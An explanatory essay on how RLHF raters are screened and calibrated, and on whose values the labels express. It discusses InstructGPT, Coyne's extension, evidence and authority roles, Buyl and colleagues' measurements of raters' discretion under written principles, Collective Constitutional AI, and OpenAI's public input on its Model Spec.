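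Researchers could study the selection effect without collecting new ratings. For DICES, 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations, and a trust and safety expert also labeled each conversation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people for poor-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label, but did not require the others to match the expert. They recorded the age group, gender and race of the remaining 104. Researchers could score those raters against the expert's labels, apply a cutoff of 75%, and count how many in each group would have passed.

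## Whose judgment calibrated labels express

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their raters' labels reflected the researchers' own judgment, and that this was not always appropriate. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues set the standard for a good summary themselves, which they considered fairly straightforward. For tasks where people disagree about good behavior, they warned that researcher labels are probably the wrong gold standard. They said developers should instead involve people from the groups a system affects in deciding what counts as good, and hire them as raters.

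Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless screened InstructGPT's raters against researcher labels in 2022, although the requests those raters judged included some controversial or sensitive ones. Their paper has a section on whom they were aligning the model to. It names several influences:

- The raters chose between outputs. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.
- The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases, and so stood in for OpenAI as a whole.
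- Customers supplied the prompts. Their interests can differ from their users', as when a business wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

The customers were not typical of the public either, since OpenAI took them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their method could align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, not that researchers, raters or customers were the right group. They thought no model could match everybody's preferences at once.

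Customers, researchers and raters influence different things, so their influence can't be added up as shares of one total. If a customer asks for help with a breakup message, the model gets trained on breakup messages. The researchers' rule that helpfulness comes first in training determines whether the model should write a cruel one on request. A rater's own taste may then determine only whether the message is warm or blunt.

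### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters can have. A rater might mark a joke about a religious festival as offensive when a researcher thinks it is harmless.

If the rater's role is extension, the rater's job is to give the answer the researcher would have given, so the researcher can overrule the label. If the role is evidence, the label is a reason for the researcher to reconsider, like testimony from a witness. Raters can give evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes. If the role is authority, the developer has a reason to change the model because of who made the decision, even if the researcher is still unconvinced.

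Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this kind of authority. A group of raters might, if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

Each role calls for a different way of running a rating project.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
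| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | Which output best fits company policy | Designers' gold labels, or agreement among raters | Usually a single winner |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Whether the output is true, given what the rater knows | Agreement among raters | Usually a single winner |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Whether most people would find the output offensive | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
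| Authority | A random, representative sample | How the rater, as a representative, would weigh help against harm | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The last two columns matter most for calibration. Disagreement among raters is mostly noise if they are extending the designers' judgment. But if they are reporting what a community thinks, a 60–40 split may be what the developer needs to know, and pushing raters toward agreement will destroy that information.

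Coyne classes OpenAI's projects of 2019, 2020 and 2022 as extension, and Anthropic's 2022 project, which did not select raters for agreement, as evidence. He also finds that instructions often leave the raters' role unclear. InstructGPT's raters were to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could be judged by OpenAI's policy, the rater's own views or community standards. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

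InstructGPT's longer instructions and shared chat room probably cleared up some of the confusion. But the suggested test for borderline cases relied on raters' personal preferences, since it asked what they themselves would want to receive from an assistant. That is in tension with a screening test that rewarded agreement with researchers.

### Why agreement tests rule out authority

Coyne calls a mix of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". He argues that raters' authority comes from representing the public, independently of what the designers want. Designers remove that independence by selecting raters for agreement, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they deviate, so the raters who remain cannot have authority over the designers.

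One objection is that raters never had any independence to lose, because the developer hires them and designs the task. Coyne replies that institutions often create bodies they do not control, such as independent government agencies. The comparison also shows that members of an independent body must be able to disagree without being dismissed. If a government appointed a central bank's board and dismissed anyone who voted for a rate it disliked, the board would be obedient, even if the original appointees were a perfect sample of the country.

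The argument holds even if dismissing raters doesn't change the labels. If the researchers happened to share the public's views, a screened pool would reach the same verdicts as an unscreened one. But people who failed the test for disagreeing would still have had no say, and on Coyne's account the authority depends on who takes part.

A representative panel can still have some training and testing. Courts instruct jurors on the law and can remove one who sleeps through the evidence, but they can't remove a juror for leaning toward acquittal. A developer could teach panel members how to use the rating scale and drop those who fail an attention check. Testing conflicts with representativeness when a gold-standard item covers a contested question, such as whether an opinion about gun control is safe to express. Coyne himself allows the panel only reasonable interpretations of the question,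 so a developer would also have some grounds for rejecting a rater who marked recipes as hate speech.

If a company says that experts or representatives of the public judged its model's behavior, it appears to share responsibility with them, even if it kept only the raters who agreed with its staff and is therefore still almost entirely responsible. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham.

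Whether the charge is fair depends on what the developer has claimed. It doesn't apply to Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote plainly that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and Coyne names no company that is guilty of it. The phrase "human feedback" is more of a problem. It's accurate, but a reader who knows nothing about screening tests could easily take it to mean that the raters decided for themselves what was good.

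### Calibrating raters to a community's view

Designers may want the model to follow the community's standard instead of their own. Coyne accepts this as an exception to his view that extension and evidence can't be combined. Raters who carry out these designers' wishes should report what the community thinks, and the developer should choose raters who know what that is.

Calibration then makes sense, as long as the reference answers come from the community. For example, a developer could ask 1,000 people whether they find each of 100 jokes offensive, and test candidates on how well they predict the results. A researcher's own opinion that a joke is harmless would not be grounds for marking a candidate wrong. If the researchers instead wrote the answers from their own impression of public opinion, raters would learn to reproduce that impression, including its mistakes.

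OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT fell in between. It defined sensitive speech by how readers would feel, and OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could identify. Coyne thinks this question was inconsistent with a project meant to extend the researchers' judgment, because it was about knowledge they lacked. His own exception seems to explain the question better. The researchers wanted to catch speech that would upset groups they knew little about, so they looked for people who knew more. The test's weak point was that its answer key came from the researchers.

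Asking raters for the community's view can also make a divided public look united. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If a representative group of raters each gave their own preference, A's Bradley–Terry score would be log(60/40), or about 0.4, higher than B's. If raters instead named the answer that most people prefer, and were right 90% of the time, the gap would be log(90/10), or about 2.2. The reward model would then learn a preference more than five times as strong as the public's. A developer can avoid this by asking raters to estimate the split and training on their estimates.

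None of this gives raters authority. A developer with a good survey of the community could ignore the raters altogether, and would be right to if the survey were more accurate than they are.

### For and against the developer's judgment

A company has some claim to decide how its product sounds. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should be excited and informal or neutral and formal. No answer is objectively correct, and he doesn't think outsiders have a right to be consulted. Companies also bear the consequences of what their models write. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

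Developer judgment can also make responsibility clearer. If a model gives harmful advice and the labels followed the company's own standard, the company can't blame a panel. Coyne thinks this may be a good reason to leave some decisions with developers, since spreading responsibility over many people can leave no one accountable.

A shared standard also makes the model more predictable. Two people who ask similar questions about a medicine would reasonably expect similar answers. If each rater applies a different idea of caution, the reward model has less consistent labels to learn from.

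The main objection is that a few people decide for millions of users who didn't choose them. Coyne calls this a risk of elitism and paternalism. The developer's interests can also conflict with the user's. A model that refuses to discuss medication protects its developer from lawsuits but may leave someone without information they need.

The arguments for accountability and consistency are weaker than they seem. Outsiders can hold a company accountable only if they can find out what standard it used, and most developers have published little about how they guide raters. Developers' judgments can also be inconsistent. OpenAI's researchers often disagreed about summaries until they had discussed them, and the answer to a rater's question may depend on which researcher is on duty. Consistent labels require a settled standard and somebody to interpret it, and people outside the company could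 provide both.

Coyne recommends assigning different kinds of judgment to different groups. Designers would decide on style, people with relevant knowledge would check facts, and a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive. The public would have authority over politically controversial choices, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that the election had a real winner, but argues that deciding whether the model should take a stance still raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

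That example shows a drawback of authority as well as its appeal. If the panel voted for refusal, users would lose a true answer to a factual question, and a developer bound by the vote could not restore it. Under Coyne's proposal, somebody must also decide which questions count as political and how much weight each kind of judgment gets in the final reward. He is right that those decisions raise the same choice between extension, evidence and authority, but a developer could know that and still not know how to make them.

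### What written principles leave to raters

One response to these problems is to publish the standard. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. It argues for Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model revises and compares outputs using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

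Publishing principles helps only to the extent that they determine the labels. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room they leave. They sorted comparisons into three kinds:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors one output, and no principle favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one output and some favor the other.
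- **Indifference:** no principle favors either output.

The team used 21 principles, including that an AI should be helpful, avoid racism and protect free speech. GPT-4o judged which output better followed each one. The team then looked at human labels in two public datasets: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and a safety dataset from Peking University.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. In the consensus cases, raters following the principles should always have picked the output those principles favored. Yet in Anthropic's data they picked the other output 28.9% of the time. In the Peking University data, they did so 14.4% of the time when choosing the better answer overall, 14.0% when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness.

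Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the team tested raters against principles it chose afterwards. A "consensus" could also consist of a single principle, with the other 20 favoring neither output. And GPT-4o could be wrong about which output followed a principle better, as the team acknowledges.

Ordinary mistakes could explain much of the rest. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on 63% of a separate sample. If both groups were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Raters should make fewer mistakes than that when the principles all agree, so mistakes probably don't explain all of the rest, but they leave much less of it to attribute to arbitrary judgment.

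The conflict cases are more informative about whose values the labels express. For each pair of principles, the team counted how often raters sided with one over the other, and gave every principle a weight w such that

P(rater sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to principles instead of outputs. In Anthropic's data, no principle won every conflict. The highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech were near the bottom. That order is unsurprising for labels about harmlessness.

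A developer could use the same method to check its calibration by comparing the weights implied by its researchers' labels with those implied by its raters' labels. If it published both sets of weights, outsiders could see what the raters had learned to prioritize, which they could not tell from a list of principles alone.

Even good labels may not be enough to make a language model judge as the raters do. Reward models trained on the human labels ranked pairs of principles in a different order from the raters in about 14% to 21% of cases. Language models trained with those reward models did so in 44% to 71% of cases, compared with about 50% for a random order. The language models had differed from the raters almost as much before this training, so it hardly changed how they judged. But the team measured this by asking the models to choose between two outputs. A model can learn to write answers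 that raters like without getting better at judging answers written by others, so the result is weak evidence about the answers that users receive.

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. Judges give reasons, follow precedents and can be overturned on appeal, whereas a rater usually records only a choice. The team likens current practice to a "kangaroo court". That comparison is unfair to the 2020 summarization project, where answers to common questions worked a little like precedents and raters could discuss a disputed label with a researcher. But the researchers both made the rules and settled the disputes, and outsiders could not read their decisions.

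### Letting other people set the standard

Raters can be calibrated to anyone's answers, so a developer that wants to give up some control could let other people write the gold-standard items. A developer could follow Stiennon and colleagues' advice about affected groups this way. For outputs about disability, disabled people could write the reference answers and explanations used to train all raters. The raters would then be applying that group's judgment to more outputs, and selecting raters for agreement with the reference answers would no longer conflict with the group's authority.

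Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when an output affects that group most, but OpenAI did not adopt the idea for InstructGPT. Even with this weighting, members of the group would still disagree, and the developer would still choose which of them to ask.

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, which applies a similar idea to software that detects toxic comments. According to Coyne, the method models every rater in a dataset and lets whoever runs the software choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions. It makes that choice visible but still depends on it. Gordon and colleagues report that properly counting the labels of smaller groups lowers the software's measured performance, because no classifier can satisfy everyone.

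#### A constitution from public votes

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues let members of the public write the principles for a model. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them.

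To avoid simply following the majority, the team divided participants into two opinion groups based on how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. It scored each rule by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring rules until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. A rule with 98% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller scores 0.69 and is excluded, even though it has slightly more support overall.

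*Alignment as Jurisprudence* welcomes the experiment but describes it as a kind of majority rule. The cutoff was stricter, since no rule could pass with less than about 72% support in either group. The drawback is that when the groups disagreed strongly, neither side's rule could enter the constitution. Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers should not set the standard for such disagreements, and the public constitution does not settle them.

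The researchers also made many choices that could affect the outcome. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and the survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They wrote 21 rules to start the discussion, which Buyl and colleagues later used as their principles, and based seven of those on principles in Anthropic's constitution. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and rules they considered unsuitable, 275 rules were left. For example, they removed a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. Huang and colleagues describe these decisions openly and say they tried to change participants' wording as little as possible.

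They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did as well as the second on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

These are real differences, but it's unclear which rules caused them. The team had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained this way follow a particular principle. A language model also had to interpret the public's rules during training. If a developer checked those interpretations against labels from its own staff, the staff's judgment would again determine which interpretations counted as correct.

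#### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has asked the public about a standard it had already written. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, describes more fully how the company handles such input.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably differ, and explained their choices. They did not review the Model Spec itself, but OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying it.

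People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the average overstates how widely the Model Spec is accepted on those subjects. Some of the agreement may also have little to do with the document. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

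Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals to clarify ambiguous wording or change a principle. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which to adopt. They considered the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that participants could not see from single conversations, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules highest in the document's hierarchy.

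The known results are modest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, OpenAI clarified its wording on political content but put off changes on tailored political content and erotica. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) attributes the delays to the risk of political messages aimed at individuals and the need for more research on erotica. Both subjects were in areas where participants had disagreed most with the Model Spec.

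In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public views but had no authority. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it listed the legitimacy of a partly automated process among its concerns. There are good reasons for some of the review, though OpenAI decided when they applied. For example, a person ranking answers to one political question can't judge what would happen if millions of people received persuasive messages.

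OpenAI disclosed that arrangement, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding its responsibility. Its description of the project's purpose is harder to defend. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presented collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behavior is shaped, but the participants in 2025 could only advise OpenAI.
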